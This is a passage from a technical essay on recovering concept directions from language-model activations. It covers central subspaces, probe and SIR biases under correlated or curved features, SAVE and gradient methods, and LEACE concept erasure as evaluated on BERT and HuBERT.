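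Copies can also be outside the activation under study. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives an example in which the line through (1, 0) and the line through (1, 1) are both minimal for capturing what a vector of predictors adds once another predictor is known. This would happen, for instance, if the activation at another token position already contained the second coordinate, x2, because x1 and x1 + x2 would then add the same information. Attention in a language model copies information between positions, so there may be no unique direction at one position once the other positions are treated as known.

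In the paper's second example, the response depends on the sum of x1 and the other predictor. Reducing only the vector keeps two numbers, x1 and the other predictor, although their sum would be enough. Similarly, a researcher who analyses one token position at a time can keep more than the label requires.

### When the label's subspace is the network's

Suppose now that a central subspace exists. The researcher hopes that it matches something in the network. Call c1'x, ..., ck'x the network's concept coordinates, meaning the numbers from which the later layers take the concept, and let C be the span of c1 to ck. The central subspace equals C exactly when two conditions hold:

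1. The label depends on the activation only through the concept coordinates.
2. Every coordinate affects the label, whichever axes one chooses within C.

We first show that the two conditions imply that C is the central subspace. By the first condition, C is sufficient, so it contains the central subspace, which lies inside every sufficient subspace. If the central subspace were smaller than C, we could choose axes for C whose first few spanned the central subspace. The last coordinate would then add no information about the label once the others were known, which the second condition rules out. Conversely, if the central subspace equals C, then C is sufficient and no smaller subspace is, so both conditions hold.

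The first condition fails when the experimenter's label contains something that the network's version of the concept lacks. Suppose the label is true birth year, scaled to be normal with variance 1. The network's concept coordinate equals the true year plus an error with variance 0.25, because the network stores the wrong year for some people. Another coordinate, which reflects the person's occupation, equals the true year plus independent noise with variance 1. The best prediction of the label weights each coordinate by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives the direction (4, 1). The line along this direction is the central subspace, and it lies 14 degrees from (1, 0), the only direction the network uses to answer questions about birth years. The occupation coordinate gets weight because it helps correct the errors in the concept coordinate.

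The second condition fails when a network holds two numbers, p and q, on separate coordinates before adding them, and a researcher labels each input with the sum. The label depends only on p + q, so the central subspace is the line spanned by (1, 1), although the network uses the whole plane. The condition has to hold for every choice of axes because p and q each affect the label, but p − q adds no information about it once p + q is known. Labelling each input with both numbers would recover the plane.

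A researcher cannot verify these conditions from activations and labels alone, because the concept coordinates are unknown. The conditions can still help find weak points in an experiment. The first is especially likely to fail when the concept being studied tends to occur with another.

### Two concepts that tend to occur together

Let T1 and T2 be two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, each equal to +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. Suppose that their correlation is 0.5, which means that they agree in 75% of inputs. The network writes them along orthogonal directions of length one:

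x1 = T1 + n1

x2 = T2 + n2

Here n1 and n2 are independent normal noise with variance s². The right direction for T1 is (1, 0), which is both the pattern and the filter when the concepts are uncorrelated. Any error therefore comes from the correlation between the concepts.

When T1 goes from −1 to +1, the average of x1 rises by 2 and the average of x2 rises by 1, because T2 tends to follow T1. The difference of means is (2, 1), which stays 26.6 degrees from the right direction even with more inputs or less noise.

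A least-squares probe multiplies by the inverse covariance, which partly corrects for the overlap. For a correlation r, its direction is

(1 + s² − r², r s²)

With r = 0.5 and s² = 1, this is (1.75, 0.5), or 15.9 degrees off. With s² = 0.1, it is (0.85, 0.05), or 3.4 degrees off. The same formula gives the other angles below.

| Correlation between the concepts | Error of the difference of means | Error of the probe, noise variance 1 | Error of the probe, noise variance 0.1 |
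|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 5.8° | 1.1° |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 15.9° | 3.4° |
| 0.9 | 42.0° | 37.1° | 17.2° |
| 1 | 45.0° | 45.0° | 45.0° |

The noise matters because without it x1 would determine T1 completely, and x2 would add no information. When x1 is noisy, x2 helps predict T2, which helps predict T1, so a probe trained only to predict T1 should use x2.

It would be wrong to blame the probe for failing to find the central subspace here, because the central subspace contains the second concept too. At a correlation of 0.5, the log odds that T1 = +1 are

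2x1/s² + log[(3e^(x2/s²) + e^(−x2/s²)) / (e^(x2/s²) + 3e^(−x2/s²))]

The second term is not linear in x2, so no single linear combination of x1 and x2 determines the total, and the central subspace is the whole plane. The second term stays between −1.1 and 1.1, while the first term at x1 = 1 is 2 when the noise variance is 1 and 20 when it is 0.1. The second concept therefore matters much less in the low-noise case.

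A researcher who has labels for both concepts can solve the problem by holding T2 fixed. Among inputs with T2 = +1, the difference of means for T1 is exactly (2, 0). Regressing the activation on both labels also recovers the right direction, for any correlation short of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, though, the variance of the estimate is about 5.3 times what it would be with the same number of inputs and uncorrelated labels.

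At a correlation of 1, no method can separate the two concepts. The label columns T1 and T2 are then identical, and every activation equals T1 · (1, 1) plus noise. A network that represents T1 along (1, 1) and has no direction for T2 would produce the same data.

### An experiment with controlled correlations

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied real language models using sentences in which they varied the correlation between concepts from 0 to 1. They wrote a grammar that generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences in English, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two concept values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, they sampled more of the sentences that had both.

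They then trained logistic probes, one for each concept value, on the middle layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features without seeing any labels. They scored each method by correlating the true label with the probe's output, or with the best-matching autoencoder feature, and averaging over concepts. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a probe that relied on the wrong concept would score lower.

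The probes' scores stayed level until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, then fell. The probes still beat the autoencoders at correlations up to 0.9, usually by a large margin. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone who already knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method, and that with the best method, a confounding concept may not be a problem unless the correlation is nearly complete.

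The two-concept example suggests more caution about directions. On test data with uncorrelated concepts, a probe at an angle θ from the right direction has an expected score of

cos θ / √(1 + s²)

The cosine changes very little near an angle of zero, so moderate rotations barely lower the score. With a noise variance of 1, the score falls only from 0.71 to 0.68 as the training correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the probe turns by 15.9 degrees. At a correlation of 0.9, the score is 0.56. With a noise variance of 0.1, it is 0.95 at both 0 and 0.5, and 0.91 at 0.9. A probe that rotates steadily should therefore produce a score that stays roughly level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declines. Averaging makes the change look smaller still, because the score covers all four concepts while the sampling correlates the values of only two. The experiment is good evidence that probes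 keep detecting a concept under moderate confounding, but not that they keep pointing in the same direction.

One type of autoencoder, the sparse shift autoencoder, kept a level score as the correlation between two concepts rose to 1. It trains on the difference between the activations of two sentences and assumes that few concepts change at once. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without assumptions, so this result depends either on the sparsity assumption or on a score that doesn't fall when the concepts are mixed.

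They also tested whether well-separated features let them control each concept separately. For each concept, they set the best-matching autoencoder feature to five times its highest observed value and used probes on the final layer to measure how much every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on the others. For a standard autoencoder on Pythia-70M, the score averaged 0.29 when the training correlation was 0.1 and 0.31 when it was 0.9. Most of the effect therefore fell on unintended concepts even when the training data were almost free of confounding.

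### What theorems about language models add

The experiments above take for granted that a model represents concepts linearly. A recent line of theory tries to derive this from the way language models are trained. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, imagine that hidden concepts, each with a finite number of values, generate both a context and the token that follows it. A model learns to predict the next token from the context. Their theorem describes the model's final representation f, the vector that it compares with an output vector for each token to get the token's probability:

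f ≈ A p + b

Here p is the vector of log probabilities of every combination of concept values given the context, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant vector. If two contexts differ in only one concept, their representations differ along a direction that A determines. This would explain why concepts have directions.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Training has succeeded completely, so that the model's predictions match the true distribution of the next token.
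- There are enough tokens with sufficiently different output vectors to span the representation space. This is plausible, since randomly initialised vectors almost never line up exactly.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The tokens used in the proof have nearly the same distribution of concepts, and learning which of them came next barely changes the probabilities of the concepts given the context.

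The last of these conditions looks demanding, though Liu and colleagues consider them all mild. By Bayes' rule, if two tokens have nearly the same distribution of concepts, then for most combinations of concepts the choice between those tokens hardly depends on the concepts. The condition keeps the approximation error small, but it also limits how much information the tokens in the proof can carry about the concepts.

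Even if every assumption holds, the theorem leaves A unknown. The list p has one entry for each combination of values, so 13 binary concepts give it 8,192 entries. That is twice the number of coordinates in a Llama-2-7B activation, so the activation cannot determine the whole list. Two models can also make identical predictions while the angle between the same two concepts differs, because the predictions depend only on the products f'g, where g is a token's output vector. Multiplying every f by an invertible matrix M and every g by the transposed inverse of M can change the angles between concepts but leaves all these products unchanged.

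In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive a version that doesn't require listing every combination of concepts. If the context alone almost determines the concepts, the representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of the individual concepts. Their method is designed to undo this mixture without labels. They acknowledge that many different decompositions produce the same representations, especially when there are more concepts than coordinates. To choose among them, the method assumes that only a few concepts are active in any context. Even then, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some may capture noise.

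These theorems give a researcher with labels a reason to expect suitable directions in the final layer. They don't cover layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, where Emneby and colleagues fitted their birth-year probe. The researcher also still needs well-chosen inputs. If the log probabilities of two concepts rise and fall together across the prompts, the researcher can recover only the sum of the corresponding columns of A from the activations, as in the two-concept example at a correlation of 1.

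### Choosing inputs that separate concepts

Researchers have found probes that track a correlated feature instead of the intended concept. The most direct protection is to use inputs with a balanced crossing, in which every value of one concept occurs equally often with every value of the other. For tense and sentence length, this means equal numbers of short past-tense, long past-tense, short present-tense and long present-tense sentences. The correlation between the two concepts is then zero, and both the difference of means and the least-squares probe find the right direction in the two-concept example.

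If the inputs already exist, the researcher can weight them instead. At a correlation of 0.5, each input whose two labels differ needs three times the weight of an input whose labels match. At 0.9, it needs 19 times the weight, and the labels differ on only 50 inputs in 1,000, so the estimate depends heavily on a few examples. Crossing also quickly becomes harder as concepts are added, because ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations and natural text may contain no examples of some.

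A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "she walks home" and "she walked home". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two sentences share, including unlabeled features, and leaves the pattern plus any side effects of the edit. Computing the filter also requires the covariance of activations on ordinary inputs.

An edit that changes the concept always changes some words too. If every past-tense verb in the pairs is regular, tense is perfectly correlated with the ending "-ed", and the average difference may represent the ending. Adding irregular verbs such as "sang" and "went" breaks this correlation. Adding more regular verbs would only give a more precise estimate of the mixture of tense and ending.

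Varied contexts help with confounders that the researcher can't label. Suppose that T1 and T2 have a correlation of 0.5 in news articles and −0.5 in fiction. The difference of means for T1 then tilts 26.6 degrees towards T2 in news and 26.6 degrees away from it in fiction. The two estimates are 53.1 degrees apart, which reveals a problem even if nobody has measured T2. Pooling equal numbers from both sets brings the correlation to zero and gives the right direction. According to Mueller and colleagues, research on recovering hidden causes from data uses both contrastive pairs and multiple environments to identify factors that couldn't be identified otherwise.

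Varying the inputs also helps with redundant coordinates. The birth-year prompts all followed one template, so they don't determine any direction along which the activations stay constant across those prompts. The activations may vary along that direction once the names appear in questions, biographies or lists. The new inputs can also rotate the filter, so a claim about a filter needs to specify the set of inputs as well as the model and the layer.

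## Choosing an estimator and knowing its bias

Some estimators converge to the wrong direction however many labels a researcher collects, even when the inputs are well chosen. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) calls existing algorithms for extracting concept vectors "incredibly brittle" because so much depends on subtle algorithmic choices. Some of this brittleness is predictable, because each estimator summarises the activations in its own way, for example by class averages or class covariances, and turns the summary into a direction under assumptions that the activations may not meet.

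### Estimators based on averages

Let δ be the difference between two classes' average activations, and Σ the covariance of all the activations. The difference of means returns δ. SIR, discriminant analysis and the least-squares probe all return Σ⁻¹δ. With labels T = ±1, logistic regression returns the w that, together with a constant c, minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−T(w'x + c)))

All of these estimators return a single direction for a binary label. For SIR, this follows from the earlier limit of H − 1 directions, with H = 2. The two centred class averages lie on one line through the origin, so SIR finds at most one direction even if the central subspace is a plane. A finer label can help, such as sentiment on a five-point scale, which allows up to four directions.

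Two conditions determine whether SIR recovers the central subspace. Let the columns of B span that subspace.

- **Linearity:** the expected activation given B'x is a linear function of B'x.
- **Coverage:** the class averages, multiplied by Σ⁻¹, span the whole central subspace.

The linearity condition ensures that the estimator finds no wrong directions, and the coverage condition ensures that it misses no right ones. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) notes that linearity holds when activations are elliptically symmetric, which includes normally distributed activations, and that statisticians regard the condition as mild.

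Logistic regression also benefits from linearity. The label is independent of x given B'x, so by Jensen's inequality, for any weights w, replacing w'x with its expected value given B'x can't raise the average loss. Under linearity, that expected value is a linear function of B'x, so some weights inside the central subspace do at least as well as w. This argument holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, even if the true relationship isn't logistic, but it doesn't cover a ridge penalty on the weights. Without linearity, logistic regression still finds the right direction if the log odds are linear in the activation.

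### When the class averages are equal

Suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and another encodes this for the verb. A researcher labels each sentence by whether the two agree. We can idealise the coordinates as independent standard normal variables x1 and x2, and the label as the sign of x1x2. The central subspace is then the whole plane, since neither coordinate alone is enough to determine the label.

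Replacing x by −x leaves the label unchanged, so both class averages are zero. The difference of means is therefore zero, SIR finds no direction, and coverage fails completely. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when class averages are equal, no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss, so logistic regression fails too. *Model-based SIR for dimension reduction* (2015) describes the same failure for symmetric relationships in general.

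The theorem is about training losses, not accuracy. A rule that predicts "agree" only when (x1 + x2)/√2 exceeds 0.67 is right 62.5% of the time, but minimising a convex loss wouldn't find it. A probe that scores at chance therefore doesn't show that the activation lacks the concept, or even that no linear threshold could detect it.

The class covariances do contain the label. The average of |x1x2| is 2/π, or 0.637, so the covariance matrices are

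- when the signs agree: rows (1, 0.637) and (0.637, 1)
- when they differ: rows (1, −0.637) and (−0.637, 1)

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) uses this difference. After whitening, it computes the covariance Σ_y within each class or slice and takes the leading eigenvectors of

E[(I − Σ_y)²]

The overall covariance is now I, so this matrix measures how far each class's covariance departs from I. Squaring stops the departures from cancelling. Here I − Σ_y has zeros on the diagonal and ±0.637 off it, so its square is 0.405 times the identity for both classes. Both directions in the plane therefore have eigenvalue 0.405, while coordinates of independent noise have eigenvalue zero, so SAVE finds the plane exactly.

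Directional regression compares pairs of inputs instead. Let z and z̃ be the whitened activations of two independent inputs with labels y and ỹ. If the labels carried no information, the average of (z − z̃)(z − z̃)' would be 2I for every pair of labels. Directional regression squares the departure from 2I and averages over pairs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments*, give an expanded formula, which uses both averages and second moments:

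2E[E(zz'|y)²] + 2(E[mm'])² + 2E[m'm]E[mm'] − 2I

where m is the average of z given y. For the product label, m is zero and both directions in the plane get the eigenvalue 0.811.

Methods that use class variances, such as SAVE, need more assumptions and more data than SIR. Liu and colleagues, two of whose new estimators use variances, require linearity and also constant variance, which means that the covariance of the activation given B'x must not depend on B'x. SAVE is also weak on concepts that mainly shift the average. If two classes share a covariance and SIR's eigenvalue is α, SAVE's is α², so a concept that accounts for 10% of the variance along its direction has an eigenvalue of 0.1 under SIR but only 0.01 under SAVE. For Llama-2-7B, each class covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate.

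### When activations lie along a curve

Now suppose that a network stores birth years along a bend. The coordinate x1 rises steadily with the year, while x2 is high for both early and late years:

x2 = x1² − 1 + e

Here x1 and e are independent standard normal variables. The label is whether x1 exceeds 1, so the central subspace is the line spanned by (1, 0). The linearity condition fails because the expected value of x2 given x1 is quadratic in x1.

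The two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 3. In the positive class, where x1 exceeds 1, both coordinates average 1.525. In the other class, both average −0.288. The difference of means is therefore proportional to (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the right direction. SIR divides by the variances and returns (1, 1/3), which is 18.4 degrees off. More data does not reduce either error. High values of x2 are more common in the positive class, and SIR cannot detect that x1 already explains this.

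SAVE does no better, with an error of 18.8 degrees. It also gives a second direction an eigenvalue of 0.11, against 0.46 for the first, which could lead a researcher to report a plane instead of a single direction. Logistic regression without a penalty gets the direction exactly right because only the line x1 = 1 separates the classes perfectly.

### Whether activations meet the linearity condition

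The usual defence of the linearity condition is a 1993 theorem by Peter Hall and Ker-Chau Li. According to *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification* (2016), the theorem shows that a direction drawn at random from the unit sphere nearly satisfies the condition when the data have many dimensions, even if their distribution isn't spherically symmetric. In *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* (2013), Leeb proved a similar result for constant variance and showed that both properties hold for most directions and most values along them.

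Even with 4,096 coordinates, the theorem covers only most directions, not all of them. Leeb points out that SIR and SAVE assume these properties for one particular projection, the one onto the central subspace. Training shapes the directions that represent a concept, so there is little reason to treat them as random draws.

This can matter a lot, as the curved example shows if we include 4,094 more coordinates of independent standard normal noise alongside x1 and x2. A random direction then puts weights of only about 1/64 on x1 and x2, so the bend hardly affects it, and the condition nearly holds for almost every direction. But it still fails for (1, 0), and SIR is still 18.4 degrees off.

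Separate clusters are less of a problem than they may appear. Suppose two equally common classes have normal activations with means a and −a and the same covariance W. Their overall distribution can be far from normal. But if b = W⁻¹a, the expected activation given b'x is

a(b'x)/(b'a)

in both classes, so linearity holds exactly for the direction that matters.

Curved features are more worrying. Heinzerling and Inui needed several dimensions for most numeric properties, as one would expect if the values lie along a curve, although this doesn't prove that they do. Sparse features can also break linearity. If a feature for French text and one for German text are never active together, the expected German value drops to zero as soon as the French value is positive and stays there, so the relationship is a step rather than a line. When both features are rare, the step is small compared with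 the variation in either, so the resulting bias may also be small.

To check for such problems, Leeb recommends a diagnostic, due to Li, that takes a given direction and finds the other direction whose expected value is most nonlinear in it. A simpler check is to whiten the activations to get z, take the unit-length estimated direction v, and average z(v'z)². If linearity holds for v, this average has no component perpendicular to v. In the curved example, the component is 0.58 even when v is SIR's incorrect direction, so a researcher using this check would detect the problem. With thousands of coordinates, sampling noise alone makes the component nonzero, so the researcher needs to compare it with what chance would produce.

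### Remedies and random stimuli

*The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) lists three remedies: collect data with a roughly elliptical distribution, transform the predictors to be normal, or reweight the observations. Transforming one coordinate at a time wouldn't fix the curved example, since x2 would still be high at both ends of x1. Reweighting could, but it requires estimating the joint density, which is unrealistic in thousands of dimensions without reducing the dimension first.

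Neuroscientists often use the first remedy. To find what makes a visual neuron fire, they show an animal random stimuli from a symmetric distribution, such as normal white noise, so linearity holds by design. They then average the stimuli that came just before a spike. This spike-triggered average is SIR with two slices, spike and no spike. White noise has the same variance in every direction, so the pattern and the filter coincide. Comparing the covariance of the stimuli that preceded spikes with the covariance of all stimuli is the counterpart of SAVE.

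Natural images don't have this symmetry. In 2003, Tatyana Sharpee, Nicole Rust and William Bialek proposed a method for such stimuli that doesn't assume normality. It searches for the projection that carries the most information about spikes. In the curved example, this criterion would pick x1, which determines the label completely.

Random stimuli are hard to use for probing because nobody can say what birth year, for example, a random vector of 4,096 numbers represents. In neuron experiments, the label is simply whether the neuron fires. A researcher could insert random vectors at a layer and record the model's answers. The linearity condition would then hold, but the experiment would measure how later layers respond to activations that the network may never produce on real text, not how the concept is distributed in ordinary activations.

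### Gradient-based methods

Another family of methods avoids the linearity condition by fitting a flexible predictor and finding which changes to the activation alter its output. Suppose the expected label given an activation x is g(B'x) for some smooth function g. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to x is B∇g(B'x), which always lies in the span of B. Averaging the outer products of these gradients over the inputs gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors estimate that span. For a binary label, the expected value determines the whole distribution, so modeling only the expected value loses no information.

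Recursive feature machines repeat two steps, starting with M = I:

1. Fit a kernel regression f to the labels. A kernel regression predicts from similar training examples, and here similarity depends on the distance (x − x̃)'M(x − x̃).
2. Replace M with the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)' over the training inputs.

Directions that strongly affect the prediction get more weight in the next round's distances, and the others get less. After a few rounds, the method takes the leading eigenvector of M as the concept vector.

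UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes the largest application to language models, which Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. They extracted directions for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations. Finding and steering a concept's patterns took under a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training samples.

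Beaglehole and colleagues also compared recursive feature machines with linear probes as detectors of unwanted content, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With the best single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, recursive feature machines scored 0.850 at detecting harmful content on the AgentHarm dataset, against 0.731 for logistic regression and 0.669 for linear regression. On toxic messages, linear regression scored higher than recursive feature machines, 0.734 to 0.686, and it also scored higher on the two smaller models. On untruthful answers, the three methods scored within 0.002 of each other.

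Combining layers narrowed the gap between linear regression and recursive feature machines on AgentHarm. Using linear regression throughout scored 0.825 on the 70B model, compared with 0.847 for the best combination that included recursive feature machines. On toxic messages, using linear regression throughout scored highest, at 0.754, while GPT-4o scored 0.544 when judging the messages directly.

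The nonlinear method sometimes detects a concept much better, but not reliably. The improvement may be inconsistent because a few hundred activations with thousands of coordinates tend to be about equally far apart, which makes kernel regression behave much like linear regression. These scores measure detection, and a good detector doesn't necessarily recover the central subspace.

The table shows what each estimator returns in the two examples with unlimited data.

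| Estimator | Product label (correct answer: the plane) | Curved activations (error from the correct line) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Nothing | 45.0° |
| SIR, discriminant analysis, least squares | Nothing | 18.4° |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | Nothing | 0° |
| SAVE | The plane | 18.8° |
| Directional regression | The plane | 24.1° |
| Gradients of an accurate nonlinear fit | The plane | 0° |

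The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because it depends on an accurate nonlinear fit, which is hard to get in thousands of dimensions. The method must also keep enough eigenvectors. In the product example, two matter equally, so keeping only the leading one would return an arbitrary line in the plane they span.

A sensible approach is to start with a linear probe and compare it with a nonlinear one on held-out inputs. If the nonlinear probe is clearly better, the class covariances are worth examining. Even if the two are equally accurate, the linear probe's direction can be wrong, because a rotated probe may predict nearly as well.

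### What LEACE reads and what it removes

Erasure methods approach the same problem from the other side, by asking what to delete so that a concept is no longer detectable. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that linear predictors can do no better than a constant exactly when all class averages are equal. An affine edit achieves this only if its linear part sends every difference between class averages to zero. Many edits qualify, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean square:

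r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations, μ is their mean, and P projects onto the span of the whitened differences between class averages. With two classes, that span is the line through Wδ, so

P = Wδδ'W / (δ'Σ⁻¹δ)

Substituting this into the first formula, with W⁻¹W = I and WW = Σ⁻¹, gives

r(x) = x − δ · [δ'Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δ'Σ⁻¹δ)

The bracket is the centred activation's score along the SIR direction, Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE subtracts along the difference of means, δ, so it measures along the filter and removes along the pattern. With more than two classes, the differences between class means form the columns of a matrix D. LEACE then measures along the columns of Σ⁻¹D, which span the full set of SIR directions, and removes along the columns of D.

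In the earlier two-coordinate example, with z1 = T + u and z2 = u + e, the pattern was (1, 0) and the filter (5, −4). LEACE turns (z1, z2) into (0.8z2, z2), replacing the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. This keeps as much of the interference u as possible. The mean squared change to the activation is 1.2, whereas setting z1 to zero would give 2.0 and remove no more of the concept.

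*MidSteer* (2026) proves that when the covariance is the identity, LEACE reduces to a common form of steering, which subtracts the activation's component along the difference of means. On activations with unequal variances, this simpler edit still equalises the class means but changes the activations more than necessary.

Like SIR, LEACE misses a concept when the class averages are equal. They are equal for the product label, so LEACE changes nothing, and a probe given x1x2 still classifies every input correctly. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends LEACE to covariances by applying a different transformation to each class. This requires the label of every input, and the edit can add information about the label. The paper therefore also gives a label-free approximation that projects out directions where the class covariances differ.

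*MANCE* (2026) takes a similar step for binary concepts. After LEACE, it computes Δ, the covariance of one class minus that of the other, and removes the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size. This is nearly SAVE. Let p1 and p0 be the shares of inputs in the two classes. Once the averages are equal and the data are whitened, the class covariances are I + p0Δ and I − p1Δ, so SAVE's matrix is

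p1(p0Δ)² + p0(p1Δ)² = p1p0Δ²

It has the same eigenvectors as Δ. The difference is that *MANCE* doesn't whiten the data before this step.

*MANCE* keeps two eigenvectors in all 119 of its settings and describes the rest as noise. Two is the right number for the product label. If the label were instead the sign of x1x2 + x3x4, with four independent normal coordinates, the two classes' covariances would differ along four directions. A binary concept therefore doesn't limit the number of directions to two, and keeping two is an empirical choice.

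### Five estimators on BERT and HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues compared five supervised estimators on real activations. Two are probes: logistic regression and discriminant analysis. Two others use the span of the class averages or of the covariance between activations and labels, without whitening. The fifth is LEACE. They scored each subspace in four ways:

- **Retention** is a linear probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace.
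- **Leakage** is its accuracy on what remains after removing the subspace.
- **Purity** is the error rate inside the subspace when predicting a second concept, so a high value is good.
- **Interference** is the error rate for the second concept after removal, so a low value is good.

For BERT, the concepts were gender and profession in short biographies. For HuBERT, a speech model, they were phones (individual speech sounds, in 39 classes) and speaker identity, both measured at layer 11. Estimating the subspace, training the probes and testing them each used a separate set of data. The table gives percentages for three of the estimators. "Covariance" means the span of the covariance between activations and labels, which for class labels is the span of the differences between class means.

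| Concept (accuracy from full activation; from always guessing the commonest class) | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (99.1; 53.5) | Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession (74.7; 30.0) | Discriminant analysis | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
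| | Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Phone (87.8; 7.8) | Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| | Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Speaker (79.9; 2.7) | Discriminant analysis | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| | Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |

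Logistic regression behaved much like discriminant analysis, with higher retention for phones (87.0%) and similarly high leakage. The class-average method behaved much like the covariance method. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that LEACE was the best of the five overall.

They also found that the effect of removing one concept on predictions of another can be asymmetric. Removing BERT's gender direction barely affected predictions of profession, but removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A gender subspace has one dimension and a profession subspace has up to 27, so the profession subspace has more room to overlap with other information. In HuBERT, the best phone and speaker subspaces were largely separate by both measures.

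LEACE matches discriminant analysis almost exactly on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage and interference. This follows from its formula. The information a linear probe can find after a projection depends only on which directions the projection sends to zero. The part that LEACE extracts contains the same scores as discriminant analysis, because both read along Σ⁻¹D. LEACE and the covariance method both remove the span of D from the remainder. The table therefore mixes two choices, how to read a concept and how to remove it, and LEACE combines the better option for each.

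### Redundancy or the gap between filter and pattern?

Naowarat and colleagues observe that logistic regression and LEACE both retain gender almost perfectly but differ sharply in leakage. They infer that the two methods found distinct subspaces with high retention, and therefore that BERT's activations are redundant. The match between LEACE and discriminant analysis weakens this inference. LEACE's 99.3% retention comes from reading along the filter, so it is not evidence that gender can be read from a second subspace.

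The high leakage of the probes doesn't establish redundancy either, since projecting out a filter usually leaves part of the concept behind. For a single pattern a, normal classes with covariance W and the filter w = W⁻¹a, the share of the squared separation between the classes that remains is

1 − (w'w)² / [(w'Ww)(w'W⁻¹w)]

If two independent noise coordinates have variances 1 and 38, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 38), then the filter is (1, 1), and removing it leaves 90% of the squared separation. For discriminant analysis on gender, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.0%, which implies about the same loss if the classes are balanced. Uneven noise can therefore produce BERT's leakage even when the concept moves the activation along one line.

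An activation can also hold redundant copies of a concept without leakage. If two coordinates each contain the concept plus independent noise of equal variance, the pattern and the filter are both (1, 1). Removing that direction deletes everything a linear probe could recover about the concept, even though the activation held two copies. For a single direction and unlimited data, leakage to a linear probe measures the gap between filter and pattern, not the number of copies.

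Still, the finding that subspaces with high retention aren't unique holds up. The difference of means alone predicts gender with 99.1% accuracy, about as well as the discriminant direction. The two directions are different, because removing one leaves 58.6% accuracy and removing the other leaves 99.0%. The evidence is even stronger in a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify professions. Random subspaces with as many directions as there are professions predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full activation, so we can learn very little from a subspace's high retention in this model.

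In other cases, the choice between filter and pattern matters a lot. In the fine-tuned BERT, discriminant analysis retained gender with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for the covariance method. For speakers in HuBERT, the figures were 48.8% and 18.0%. A probe could also identify phones from the covariance method's speaker subspace with 39.4% error, compared with 88.3% for discriminant analysis. This is probably because activations along the directions in which speakers differ on average also vary with the sound being spoken. The filter cancels much of that variation, as it cancels the heartbeat in the brain-imaging example.

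Leakage can't distinguish separate noisy copies of a concept from a single shared one. A more direct test would be to split the activation's coordinates into two groups and train a probe on each. If both probes are accurate but make mistakes on different inputs of the same class, the groups contain separate noisy copies. If the probes make the same mistakes, the groups probably share one copy.

### Speakers the estimator has not heard

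LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it. When Naowarat and colleagues tested it on new data, leakage was 29.6% for phones (chance was 7.8%) and 54.4% for speakers (chance was 2.7%). Speaker leakage was high partly because they estimated the subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. The averages of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions, and new voices can differ along directions outside those 39. When the researchers estimated the subspace from the same recordings used to train the probe, leakage fell to chance.

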